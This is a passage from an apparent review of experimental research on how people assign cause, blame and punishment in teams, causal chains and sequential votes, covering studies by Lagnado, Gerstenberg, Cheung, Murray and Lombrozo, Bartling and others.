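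| Player | Who else would have to succeed to make the player pivotal | Original measure | Revised measure | Average blame (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.00 |
| B | A and D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.35 |
| C | D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15.35 |
| D | Either C, or both A and B | 1/2 | 3/5 | 19.25 |

The revised measure correctly puts D above C. But it does not explain why C's blame fell to 11.87 when B succeeded, since C was still one change away from being pivotal.

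### Importance before anyone acts

Both versions of the measure give every pivotal person a score of 1, so neither can rank people who were all pivotal, such as John and Hank. The same problem arises with bystanders who fail to help a victim. If one helper would have been enough, every bystander was pivotal, yet people feel less responsible when others are present.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) proposed that people also consider criticality, meaning how important someone's contribution seemed before anyone acted. They measured pivotality, the difference a person made or nearly made, with Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes needed to make the person pivotal. One of their measures of criticality compares the team's chances when the person fails and when the person succeeds:

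Criticality = 1 − P(team wins if the person fails) / P(team wins if the person succeeds)

Suppose two players each have an even chance of success. If both must succeed for the team to win, each has a criticality of 1, because the team cannot win when either fails. If one success is enough, each has a criticality of 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. For their main analysis, Lagnado and colleagues used a rule of thumb that gives similar results. It assigns 1 to anyone whose success is necessary and divides 1 equally among players who can substitute for one another.

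Forty people then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible player A was for a team's result in 36 situations. Both criticality and pivotality affected the ratings. When criticality stayed the same, A's average rating rose from 48 when A was two changes from being pivotal to 58 when A was one change away. It was 82 and 90 in two situations where A was pivotal. When pivotality stayed at 1/2, the average rating was 25 if A's criticality was 1/3 and 66 if it was 1.

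The most damaging result for degree of responsibility came from teams in which all four players failed.

| What the team needed | A's pivotality | A's criticality | When participants held A more responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 1 | 1/4 | |
| Four successes | 1/4 | 1 | Here |

When one success was enough, A could have won the game alone. When the team needed four, A's success would not have changed the result, but participants held A more responsible. The revised measure with several routes also predicts this case incorrectly.

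Lagnado and colleagues combined the two factors in a weighted formula:

Responsibility = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × pivotality

The constant a adjusts the general level of the ratings, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on criticality.

| Model | Correlation with ratings | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| Whether A was pivotal, yes or no | 0.74 | 36.1 |
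| Degree of responsibility alone | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Criticality and whether A was pivotal | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| Criticality and degree of responsibility | 0.90 | 10.8 |

Adding criticality improved the fit considerably. Measuring pivotality in degrees reduced the error but added little to the correlation, because the graded and yes-or-no versions gave very similar predictions for these situations. The combined model was also flexible, because Lagnado and colleagues let w vary between groups of situations when they compared its predictions with the ratings for each group, and they had no rule for predicting w in advance.

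Even the combined model missed some differences between pivotal players. Participants gave A an average of 95 points of blame when it would have taken three changes to stop A being pivotal, but 84 when it would have taken one. Lagnado and colleagues suggest counting these changes as well.

*Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) later compared five models of criticality. In the most successful model, a person's criticality is the chance that a winning team would have lost if that person had failed. Suppose a team wins if A succeeds or if B and C both do, and each player has an even chance of succeeding. Five of the eight possible combinations produce a win. A's success is necessary in three of them and B's in one, so A's criticality is 3/5 and B's is 1/5. The earlier rule of thumb gives A and B 1/2 each, but participants rated A as more critical.

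A model based on a person's chance of being pivotal for a loss did badly. When people judge how important someone will be, they seem to think about how that person could help the team succeed, even though they may later use the judgement to assign blame.

Quillien and Lucas tried to replace pivotality and criticality with their correlation measure of causal strength. In the supplementary information for *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, they report that this measure varied with both factors in the team data. They assumed that people mostly imagine situations close to what happened, in which pivotal players strongly affect the result.

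But when everyone fails, the measure ranks cases in the opposite order from participants. With their settings, it gives about 0.68 to each member of a failed pair that needed one success, and 0.35 to each member of a failed pair that needed two. Participants gave higher ratings to members of the pair that needed two.

The players in these experiments did not act in turn, so the results don't show whether people judge a person's importance at the start or when that person's turn comes. The timing matters when criticality is applied to John and Hank. Suppose Hank's override can only steer the car away from pedestrians. John makes a mistake on one bend in a hundred, and Hank corrects 90 per cent of his mistakes (both figures are invented). Before the bend, John's criticality is 1 − 0.9/1 = 0.1 and Hank's is 1 − 0.99/1 = 0.01, which favours blaming John. Once John has stayed in the man's lane,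 the man's life depends entirely on Hank. Hank's criticality is then 1, which favours blaming him instead.

### How easily someone could be replaced

Two people can make equally necessary contributions and still differ in how hard it would have been to find someone else. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, built a model around this difference. If the chance that each possible replacement would have been available is p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

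Replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The model predicts that people will hold someone less responsible the more likely it is that at least one replacement is available. With three possible replacements, each available 75 per cent of the time, this probability is 1 − 0.25³, or about 0.98. If each is available only 25 per cent of the time, it is about 0.58.

Wu and Gerstenberg tested the model in three experiments with 100 participants each. Half the participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor built a ship together. The other half read about a machine that needed three kinds of gear. The ship was always finished and the machine always worked, so every contributor had done what the team needed.

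In the first experiment, participants gave less credit to contributors with more possible replacements. The first replacement reduced credit the most, as the formula predicts. The model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the craftspeople and 0.96 for the gears. The number of people in the village could also have explained this result, so the second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four replacements averaged 63.3 out of 100 when all four were likely to be free, and 69.5 when all four were busy.

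These differences are fairly small, and not everyone took replacements into account. In the first experiment, a model that gave every contributor equal credit best matched the judgements of 18 of the 50 people who were asked about the craftspeople. One participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, so each person shared equally in the success regardless of who else was available.

The third experiment varied how busy the actual contributor had been. One existing theory predicts more responsibility for someone who might easily have been unavailable, because it is easier to imagine that person not contributing. Participants instead rated busier gears as less responsible, and busyness had no clear effect on their ratings of the craftspeople. Some participants thought busy people put in less effort, while others took being busy as a sign of skill.

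Wu and Gerstenberg expect the model to apply to failures too, but they tested only successes. In their example, Alice asks one of her three neighbours to water her plants, but he forgets and the plants die. He seems somewhat less responsible if the other two would also have forgotten. By the same reasoning, people might blame Hank less if most secondary drivers would not have used the override.

### Games and real harms

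The stakes in these experiments were low, since an imaginary athlete's failure to qualify harmed nobody, and Zultan and colleagues accept that their set-up was unlikely to arouse strong emotions. The players' failures also came mostly from a lack of skill or luck. An athlete who scores 4 would usually have preferred to score more, whereas a secondary driver who sees a pedestrian and doesn't use the override could simply have used it. People may care more about the last opportunity when taking it requires only a decision.

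Participants also knew exactly how individual results combined, which people often disagree about in real disputes. Anyone judging John and Hank would need to know what the override could do and how reliably it worked before calculating pivotality or criticality. Even people who agree on the facts may divide responsibility differently, as the three courts did in *Jackson v Murray*.

Finally, most participants were outside observers with nothing to gain or lose from their answers. Team members judging one another might try harder to be accurate, or might shift blame away from themselves. The observers could also give full blame to everyone, whereas a court dividing damages has to split a total. And they could blame someone harshly without either of them losing anything, unlike a person who must pay to punish someone.

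## Experiments on people who act in a causal chain

Players in team games usually want to succeed, and none of them chooses what the others do. But people who harm someone may have intended the harm, broken a rule or persuaded someone else to act for them. Psychologists have varied all of these factors, in independent sequences as well as causal chains, and some affect people's judgements more than the order of events does.

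### Intention and rule-breaking in independent sequences

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate the events in sequences that ended badly. Later agents tended to get higher causal ratings than earlier ones. Participants also rated people who had acted intentionally as more of a cause than people who had not, and they assigned more blame when the outcome was easy to foresee.

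*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) examined whether statistical principles could account for people's preference for human choices over natural events as causes. In chains where each event led to the next, this preference came partly from how sufficient participants thought each cause was to produce the outcome.

McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on sequences that ended in harm, such as a forest fire. When the first event only created an opportunity for the second, participants picked the later event as the cause if both were physical, but picked both if they were human acts. John's mistake gave Hank the chance to fail at his own job, so on this evidence many people might name both drivers as causes.

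Breaking a rule can almost cancel people's tendency to name the later agent as the cause. In one experiment, 1,283 people read about two employees, Alice and Zoe, who use the same central computer. Nobody knows that the computer sends an empty e-mail to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same moment, 81.5 per cent of participants said that both had caused the e-mail. When one logged in half an hour after the other, about 44 per cent named only the later one and about 40 per cent named both.

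In another version, the company allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone. Zoe broke this rule and logged in first. Although Alice logged in last, only 14.7 per cent of participants named her alone, while 62.7 per cent named Zoe alone. The rule had nothing to do with the e-mail. Participants may have wanted to blame Zoe, or they may have assumed that her log-in explained the unusual result because it was the unusual event that morning.

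Participants were less willing to name anyone when the log-ins deleted important customer e-mails. When Alice and Zoe logged in together without breaking a rule, 43.2 per cent said that neither had caused the loss, compared with 11.1 per cent in the version with the empty e-mail, although the women did the same thing in both. Some participants probably took the question to be about responsibility, and thought it unfair to hold people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen.

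### How one person's wrongdoing lowers another's rating

Participants in the log-in experiment had to choose one answer, so it is unclear whether Zoe's rule-breaking made her seem more of a cause or made Alice seem less of one. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues asked for separate ratings in *Causal Superseding* and found both changes. They call the second one causal superseding.

The idea comes from *Carter v. Towne* (1870), in which a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could find it, and the child was hurt. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury because the two women had been negligent, even though their negligence did not change what he had done.

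Kominsky and colleagues tested this in four experiments, using some of the stories that Knobe and Shapiro later discussed. The table gives participants' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the first event listed caused the outcome.

| Event rated, and the other event | Were both needed? | Rating when the other event was normal | Rating when it was wrong or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
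| Sue buys a bookend; Bill buys or steals its pair | Yes | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Suzy logs in; Billy does too, which deletes dangerous e-mails | Yes | 4.27 | 2.90 |
| Suzy enters a room; Billy does too, which sets off an alarm | Yes | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy enters a room; Billy does too, which sets off an alarm | No | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| A coin lands heads; a dice roll is high enough to win | Yes | 5.19 | 2.88 |
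| A coin lands heads; a dice roll is high enough to win | No | 4.27 | 4.46 |

One act can supersede another without coming after it. Bill stole his bookend the day before Sue bought hers, so she acted last but still became less of a cause. In the other stories, both events happened at the same time.

The bookend story was supposed to have a harmless outcome, but participants thought owning the pair was bad when Bill had stolen his bookend. On a scale where 4 was neutral, they rated it 2.93 in that case and 5.70 when he had bought it. A wish to excuse Sue could therefore explain her lower rating. That explanation is much less likely for the log-in story, because participants thought it was very good that the dangerous e-mails were gone.

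Kominsky and colleagues explain superseding by the possibilities people imagine. Suppose people imagine Billy arriving in 80 per cent of scenarios when he has permission and in 30 per cent when he does not (both figures are invented). If the alarm needs two people, Suzy's arrival is enough to set it off only in the scenarios where Billy also arrives. If one person is enough, her arrival always sets it off, and Billy's conduct makes no difference. This matches the pattern in the table. If people instead divided a fixed amount of causation between Billy and Suzy, her rating would fall in both cases. Kominsky and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why the wrongdoer's own rating rises.

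Something similar can happen with blame. Cushman (2008) found that when people try to cause harm and fail, others judge them more leniently if the harm then happens by independent means than if it does not happen at all, although the intention is the same in both cases.

Both drivers' failures were necessary for the pedestrian's death, so either could supersede the other. The failure that people think is worse should make the other driver seem less of a cause. For example, if people think ignoring an override is worse than staying in the wrong lane, Hank's failure should make John seem less of a cause.

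### The instigator and the executor

Cheung and colleagues ran four studies of causal chains in which two people work together, which few earlier experiments had looked at. Each study involved an instigator, who orders an attack, and an executor, who carries it out. All the participants were from the UK.

The first study had 90 participants. In the story, Adam contacts Ben online, meets him and gives him specific instructions for attacking a woman called Veronica. He also tells Ben to make it look like an accident. Three days later Ben attacks Veronica in her home, and she dies of her injuries. At the trial, Ben says he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says that Ben's actions were the main cause of her death.

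Participants rated both men twice. In one set of ratings, they could give each man any number from 0 to 100, and in the other, the two numbers had to add up to 100. Cheung and colleagues converted the unconstrained ratings into shares and averaged the two sets.

| Judgement | Adam, the instigator | Ben, the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the death | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| Blame | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| Punishment | 45.6 | 54.4 |

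Participants held the last actor, Ben, only slightly more responsible than the other man, whereas the last-opportunity principle would put responsibility mainly on Ben. The gap was about twice as large for cause as for blame. This may be because blame depends on mental states as well as on causing harm, as Cushman found, and both men had agreed to the attack.

#### Distance from the death

Ben's act was closer to the death than Adam's, both in time and in the number of steps leading to it. The second study, with 256 participants, tested whether this closeness explained Ben's higher ratings. In one version of the story, Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall downstairs. Two other stories had the same structure.

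The extra step slightly lowered both men's ratings for cause and punishment, but had no clear effect on blame. On an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, its effect on causal ratings was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for being the executor rather than the instigator. When there was an extra step, participants still rated the executor higher than the instigator for cause, blame and punishment, on average across the three stories.

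In an earlier version of this study, the extra step led participants to judge the two men about equally causal and about equally deserving of punishment. The original story produced this result again, but the two new ones did not. In the original, the executor was a hired attacker, whereas in the others he was a friend or acquaintance of the instigator. Cheung and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought worse of someone who agreed to hurt a person without being paid. The study had too few participants to test differences between the stories.

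In the fourth study, the extra step had no significant effect on judgements of cause, blame or punishment, even with 384 participants. This time the stories made clear what each person intended, and participants may have relied on that instead. The evidence that distance from the outcome affects these judgements is therefore weak and inconsistent.

#### What each man intended

The third study, with 136 participants, varied whether each man meant Veronica to die. Adam told Ben either to kill her or to rough her up. Ben either meant to kill her or killed her by accident.

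Adam's intention clearly affected the ratings. When he had wanted only a beating, participants rated him well below Ben. For example, 75.8 per cent gave Ben the highest possible causal rating, but only 33.3 per cent gave it to Adam. When Adam had ordered a killing, the two men's ratings did not differ significantly, which is closer to the law's view that the hirer is at least as culpable as the killer. Ben's intention had no detectable effect on the difference between them, but the study was too small to detect a modest one.

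In the larger fourth study, the gap between the two agents' ratings narrowed when the instigator meant the victim to die and widened when the executor did. But the changes were small, and the executor's ratings were still clearly higher. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the instigator's intention reduced blame for the executor. The evidence for this is weak, because the instigator's intention significantly changed the gap in blame but not either agent's own blame rating. The clearest effects were on punishment, where each agent's intention to kill raised that agent's own rating.

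### The more necessary agent gets the lower rating

Participants in the fourth study also estimated how likely the victim's death would have been if one of the two agents had not been involved. Their average estimates were 14.8 per cent without the instigator and 22.6 per cent without the executor. They therefore thought the instigator was more necessary, but they rated the executor as more of a cause.

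This is difficult for any theory that says people identify the main cause by asking whose absence would have made the most difference. However, the difference in necessity was small, and participants thought the death would have been unlikely if either person had been absent. A simple but-for test would treat the two as roughly tied, so it could not explain the executor's lead either.

Participants may also have underestimated how replaceable the executor was. When asked what would have happened if he had refused or been unavailable, they put the chance of the instigator asking someone else at 68.6 per cent, and of the instigator doing it himself at 43.3 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 22.6 per cent chance of the death happening without the executor. Perhaps many participants did not think of a replacement until a question mentioned one. If they had, the difference in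 necessity would probably have been larger, and the executor's higher ratings even harder to explain.

Thoughts about replacements did affect ratings of the instigator. For each 10-point increase in how likely participants thought he was to ask someone else, they rated him about 3 points higher for both cause and blame. They also rated him lower if they thought the death would have happened without him. None of these answers significantly predicted ratings of the executor. This might be because executors' ratings were often close to the maximum, which left little variation to predict. People might also judge the person who carries out an attack differently from the instigator.

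### Why the executor is rated higher

One possible reason is physical force. Ben injured Veronica with his own hands, whereas Adam only spoke to Ben. In the third study, participants mostly explained their ratings of Ben by what he had physically done, but tended to explain their ratings of Adam by what he had intended.

Other research suggests that people care about how directly someone causes harm. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an experiment by Royzman and Baron, this time with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 American participants online. Both groups judged actions that caused harm directly to be less moral than actions that caused it as a by-product. But the experiment compared two ways of acting, not someone who gives an order with someone who obeys it.

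A related explanation is that Ben had more control than Adam over exactly how Veronica was harmed. Small changes in Ben's attack would have changed her injuries more than small changes in Adam's instructions. If so, Ben's lead over Adam should shrink when Adam dictates every detail, but Cheung and colleagues did not vary how detailed the instructions were. They suggest a different test, in which the executor poisons a drink and the victim dies immediately. The executor would still act just before the death, but without striking the victim.

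Foreseeability is a weaker explanation for the executor's higher ratings. In the second study, participants generally thought the outcome was more foreseeable to the executor than to the instigator. This difference was no longer significant when a later event, such as the fall, came between the attack and the outcome. Yet the executor still got higher ratings for cause, blame and punishment on average across the three stories. In the fourth study, the instigator's foreseeability rating rose from 50.3 to 76.5 out of 100 when he meant the victim to die, but this only slightly reduced the gap between the executor's and the instigator's cause ratings.

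Cheung and colleagues also suggest that participants may have thought the executor had the last opportunity to prevent the harm. Adam had three days to call off the attack, but Ben had the final opportunity because he could have changed his mind at any time before it. This explanation fits the executor's average lead in the second study even when a further event followed the attack, because his decision was still the last one either man made. It does not explain why participants rated the two men about equal for cause and punishment when Veronica survived the attack and later died in a fall. The four studies did not vary how easily the executor could refuse. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments in which one person manipulates another.

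### Manipulated agents

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) report seven experiments with 480 participants each. In one of their six stories, a man called Cedric is having breakfast outside a bistro in Manhattan. A tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, and the drug in it makes the businessman want to kill someone. He deliberately knocks over the table, and Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies.

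Like Ben, the businessman acts last, physically causes the death and means to do it. But participants held him much less responsible than in a version where a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee and he decides he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Ratings of cause, blame, free will and moral responsibility were combined on a scale from 1 to 7. Second agents who intended the death averaged 3.52 when another person had manipulated them in this way and 5.74 when the first cause was something like the pigeon.

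The other experiments tested the elements of manipulation separately. The second agent's rating did not change significantly with whether the first cause was a person or a thing, whether the first person acted intentionally, or whether that person foresaw what the second would do. Three other elements lowered the rating, as these averages for second agents who intended the death show.

| Element added to what the first agent did | Second agent's rating without it | Second agent's rating with it |
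|---|---|---|
| Intended the second agent's action, not just foresaw it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intended the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Used a drug or similar means to control the second agent's mind | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The last element had by far the largest effect. Murray and Lombrozo call it bypassing, because the first agent goes around the second agent's normal reasoning and desires. The second agent then has little real opportunity to refuse, even though he acts last and intends the result. In an earlier experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, participants likewise held a hostage less responsible for killing another hostage when hijackers had left him fewer alternatives.

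Physical force cannot explain these differences, because the second agent does the same thing in each comparison. Physical force also doesn't always put the second agent ahead. When the tourist means to kill Cedric but uses only a nut, because he knows the businessman will kill rather than be scalded, the first agent's average for causation alone was 6.08 and the second's was 5.23. In the next experiment, which used the same situation, the averages were 5.87 and 5.66. Murray and Lombrozo did not test whether these differences were significant, and their stories are stranger than those of Cheung and colleagues. But the results suggest that the executor's lead depends partly on whether he freely agreed to someone else's plan.

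The second agent's state of mind also affected judgements of the first. A first agent who foresaw the death but did not intend it was rated 5.74 when the second agent had also only foreseen it, and 5.13 when the second agent meant to kill. This resembles the legal idea that a deliberate later act can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. However, Cheung and colleagues found no significant change in ratings of the instigator when the executor intended to kill. Their instigator had at least ordered an attack, so participants may have been less ready to excuse him.

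### Robust causes

Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by the robustness of the link between a person's intentions and the outcome, meaning how well it would survive changes in the circumstances. Someone determined to reach a goal will usually find another way if the first one fails, whereas someone who causes the same outcome by accident will not. The link is less robust when a second person has to decide whether to cooperate, since, for example, a hitman might disobey the mob boss who hired him.

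*Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) tested robustness more directly. In its first experiment, 102 people watched a player throw a dart that determined how many dice a computer would roll. The player won if the dice added up to at least 6. A poor throw earned one die and a one-in-six chance of winning, while a good throw earned three dice, which produced a win in 206 of 216 combinations. A good throw was therefore a more robust cause of winning, but it also made winning more likely, so this experiment could not separate the effect of robustness from the effect of probability.

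They can differ. For example, a doctor chooses between two drugs for an illness from which 20 per cent of untreated patients recover. Patients are equally likely to be in either of two background conditions, and the doctor cannot tell which.

| Background condition | Chance of recovery with drug X | Chance of recovery with drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 100% |
| Second | 60% | 20% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

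The drugs are equally good on average, but X helps in both conditions and Y in only one. In the first condition, Y raises the chance of recovery by 80 percentage points and X by only 40, so Y looks like the stronger cause if a patient with that condition recovers. But a doctor who chose Y was lucky, and Grinfeld and colleagues expected people to hold a doctor who chose X more responsible for the recovery.

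They found this kind of split in their fourth experiment, which varied robustness while keeping the player's skill and the overall chance of success the same. Robustness raised ratings of how responsible a player was for the result, but not of how far the player had caused it. Judgements of responsibility and causation can therefore differ even when everyone knows the same facts.

By this standard, an instigator should be held highly responsible. If one executor refuses, the instigator can look for another, so the risk that a hitman will disobey does not weaken the link much when a replacement is easy to find. Participants who thought the instigator would look for a replacement gave him higher ratings. Robustness therefore helps to explain why some participants judged the instigator more harshly than others, but not why the executor was rated higher than the instigator on both blame and causation.

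### Does every link in a chain count as a cause?

Philosophers have usually assumed that if one event causes another through a series of steps, each step is also a cause of the final result. On this view, if someone flicks the first domino in a row and the last one falls, every domino in between helped to cause the last one's fall. Jonathan Livengood and Justin Sytsma tested whether ordinary people accept this assumption.

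In one of their stories, Amy wants to kill her daughter Jessica. She puts poison in Jessica's cup and goes away on business. Courtney, the babysitter, doesn't know about the poison. She gives Jessica juice in the cup, and Jessica dies. Participants mostly agreed that Amy, the first link in the chain, had caused the death, but most of them denied that Courtney, the last actor, had. This is the reverse of what the instigator studies might lead one to expect.

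The difference between Courtney and Ben is easy to explain if people care about knowledge and choice. Both act last and both are necessary for the death, but Courtney has no reason to think she should act differently. Livengood and Sytsma propose that in ordinary speech, saying that someone caused a harm tends to mean they were responsible for it. On this view, people deny that Courtney caused Jessica's death because she was not responsible.

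The pattern was similar when the steps in between were mechanical. In the scenario, a man called Trent shoots his father, Brad. Most of the 51 participants agreed that Trent caused Brad's death, but they tended to deny that the hammer of the gun or the gunpowder did. They were divided on whether the bullet did.

The wording of the questions may have produced this result. In a later test, 52 students at the University of Oldenburg read the same story and rated 28 statements that covered every pair of steps from the trigger to the death. One was "Releasing the hammer caused the death of Brad." For each statement, more than half of the students strongly agreed. Going through the steps one at a time may have made them think about mechanism rather than guilt.

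But the new questions also asked about events, such as the release of the hammer, instead of objects, such as the hammer itself. "The hammer caused Brad's death" sounds odd, unlike "releasing the hammer caused it." None of the statements named Trent, and the participants were not native speakers of English. The Oldenburg results therefore show that people can accept every link in a mechanical chain as a cause, but they do not show which of the changes led people to do so.

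The same uncertainty affects the instigator studies, where participants judged "defendants" in a criminal trial and rated cause alongside blame and punishment. Some may have treated the causal question as another question about guilt, though probably not all did, because Ben's lead in the first study was larger for cause than for blame. The Oldenburg test did not include the story about Courtney, so it is still unclear whether people who went through that story step by step would call her a cause of Jessica's death.

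## Experiments with real punishment after sequential votes

Rating blame costs participants nothing, but economists have also run experiments in which people who have lost money through a group's decision can pay to punish its members. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, used this method with 144 students in Zurich, half of them voters and half receivers.

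Three voters and three receivers formed a group. The voters decided by majority between two ways of dividing 30 points, worth 3 Swiss francs each. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave each voter 9 and each receiver 1. The voters voted in turn, and everyone in the group saw each vote. The computer then picked one receiver at random, who could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points in total from the voters. After an unfair decision, punishing cost this receiver the only point he or she had received.

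The game was anonymous and took place only once, so receivers could not hope for better treatment later. Each receiver decided in advance how to respond to all eight possible sequences of votes, knowing that one of these decisions might count. The table gives the average number of points receivers took from each voter.

| Votes, in order | Result | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
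| Unfair, unfair, unfair | Unfair | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| Unfair, unfair, fair | Unfair | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 |
| Unfair, fair, unfair | Unfair | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 |
| Fair, unfair, unfair | Unfair | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| Unfair, fair, fair | Fair | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fair, unfair, fair | Fair | 0.17 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Fair, fair, unfair | Fair | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Fair, fair, fair | Fair | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

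### The deciding voter and the last voter

Bartling and colleagues call the voter who completes the majority "pivotal", which differs from the counterfactual sense used so far. If the votes are unfair, fair and unfair, in that order, both unfair voters are pivotal in the counterfactual sense, but only the third voter completes the majority. "Deciding voter" is a clearer name for that person.

When the result was unfair, deciding voters lost 2.12 points on average. People who had voted for the unfair option earlier, while the result was still open, lost 1.72. The difference of 0.40 points is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the two sequences in which the deciding voter went third. The gaps there were 0.71 and 0.50 points, and both were significant. In the other two sequences, the deciding voter went second and lost only slightly more than the first voter, and neither difference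 was significant.

When the first two voters both choose the unfair division, the second voter settles the result. But that voter could not have guaranteed a fair division, because the third voter might still have sided with the first. After a split, the third voter can guarantee the fair division by voting for it. Receivers therefore gave the heaviest punishment to the person who had a real last chance to protect them.

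When the first two votes were split, the third voter received 56 to 59 per cent of the punishment given to the two unfair voters, and the other unfair voter received the rest. The third voter's share is close to the 54 per cent that people assigned to the executor in the first study of hired attackers.

The third voter's punishment depended on how the first two had voted, not on position alone. A third voter who chose the unfair division lost more than 2.3 points if the first two had split, but only 0.86 if both had already voted for it.

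### Punishment for votes that did no harm

Even a loss of 0.86 points is large for a vote that changed nothing. Third voters lost about as much, 0.92 points, for an unfair vote when the other two had already secured the fair division. Receivers seem to have been punishing the wish to profit at their expense. Similarly, voters who supported the unfair division while the result was open, but were then outvoted, lost 1.33 or 1.43 points, not much less than many successful unfair voters.

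Bartling and colleagues compared several possible motives statistically. By itself, whether someone had voted for the unfair option while the result was still open explained 25 per cent of the variation in punishment, and whether someone was the deciding voter explained 12 per cent. With all the motives in one model, being the deciding voter still added 0.40 points of punishment. Voting for the unfair option added 0.78, and doing so while the result was open added another 0.52.

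Some receivers may also have wanted to narrow the gap between the voters' earnings and their own. But this cannot explain why they mostly spared people who had voted fair and still received 9 points.

Unlike a rating, paying to punish shows that people care enough about a decision to give up money over it. It is weaker evidence of how strongly they distinguish between voters, because the fee was the same whomever they punished. The 7-point limit also meant that punishing one voter could leave less for another. Receivers took an average total of 4.0 to 4.3 points after each of the four unfair results, so they may have settled on a total and then divided it. Participants in Zultan and colleagues' team experiments rated blame without having to split a fixed amount.

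This makes some differences hard to interpret. When the first two votes were unfair, the first voter lost 1.50 points if the third vote was also unfair and 1.86 if it was fair. Receivers may have punished the first voter more in the second case because there were fewer culprits to punish, or because they noticed that the first voter could have changed the result.

The extra punishment for deciding voters may also not be a robust finding. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 thesis at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, repeated the voting game with a default option and found no extra punishment for deciding voters. Punishment depended instead on how unkind each person's decision was.

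### Does it matter who started it?

With three voters, the person who casts the first unfair vote is often the only unfair voter besides the one who completes the majority. Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues (2025) separated these roles in *Blame and praise* by using five voters and five recipients. They call the first person to vote for the eventual result the initiator. The third person to vote for it is the deciding voter, and the second has neither role.

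The experiment had three versions, in which recipients could punish, reward or do both. Each version had 30 voters and 30 recipients. *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022), the working paper on the same experiment, gives these averages for the first two versions.

| Voter | Points taken after an unfair result | Points given after a fair result |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 1.18 | 0.94 |
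| Second voter for the result | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Deciding voter | 1.52 | 1.19 |

Recipients did not treat initiators significantly differently from the second person to vote for the result. They punished deciding voters significantly more than either, by 0.34 and 0.53 points. The evidence that they also rewarded deciding voters more was weaker, and when recipients could both punish and reward, they did not treat deciding voters noticeably differently from the others. Among deciding voters for an unfair result, those who voted fifth lost more than those who voted fourth. This again suggests that people care about who had the final chance to secure a fair division.

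Recipients differed widely in how they punished, which the averages don't show. Among those who could only punish, half punished little or not at all. Some of the others focused on the deciding voter, and some on anyone who had voted unfair. Only two targeted the initiator. The recipients who rarely punished may have thought nobody deserved it, or may have preferred to keep the point that punishing would have cost them.

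Anselm and colleagues also tracked recipients' eye movements. After allowing for each voter's position on the screen, recipients looked slightly more at the initiator of an unfair result than at other voters, but they did not look more at the deciding voter. Where recipients looked therefore predicted poorly whom they punished.

### The power to propose

Proposing what a group will vote on gives a person more power than voting first, which gives no more power than any other vote cast while the result is open. Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2015) tested how recipients respond to this power in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*. In their first experiment, 96 people played 20 rounds in four sessions. In each round, five decision makers with different voting weights divided £23 or £25 between themselves and the recipients. One of the five proposed a division, which passed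 if it received at least 51 per cent of the weighted vote. Each recipient could then assign up to 30 deduction points at no cost.

When the decision makers kept £15 or more, recipients focused on the proposer and ignored the voting weights in about 80 per cent of cases. But very large weights also mattered. Duch and colleagues estimated how recipients would distribute their points if the group kept £20 and one member had 53 per cent of the vote while another had 2 per cent.

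| Member | Share of punishment as proposer | Share of punishment when someone else proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of the vote | About 20% | Almost none |
| 53 per cent of the vote | Almost 100% | About 85% |

The member with 53 per cent of the votes could pass or block any proposal alone. Duch and colleagues doubt that recipients recognised this veto power, because punishment of the largest member rose steadily with that member's weight and did not jump once the weight passed half.

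The proposer was also the only decision maker whose conduct the recipients could see, because recipients knew each member's weight but not how anyone had voted. An unfair proposal was clear evidence of what the proposer wanted, but any other member might have voted against it. In the Zurich and Konstanz experiments, recipients saw every vote and nobody chose the options, so the finding about proposers does not contradict the finding about initiators.

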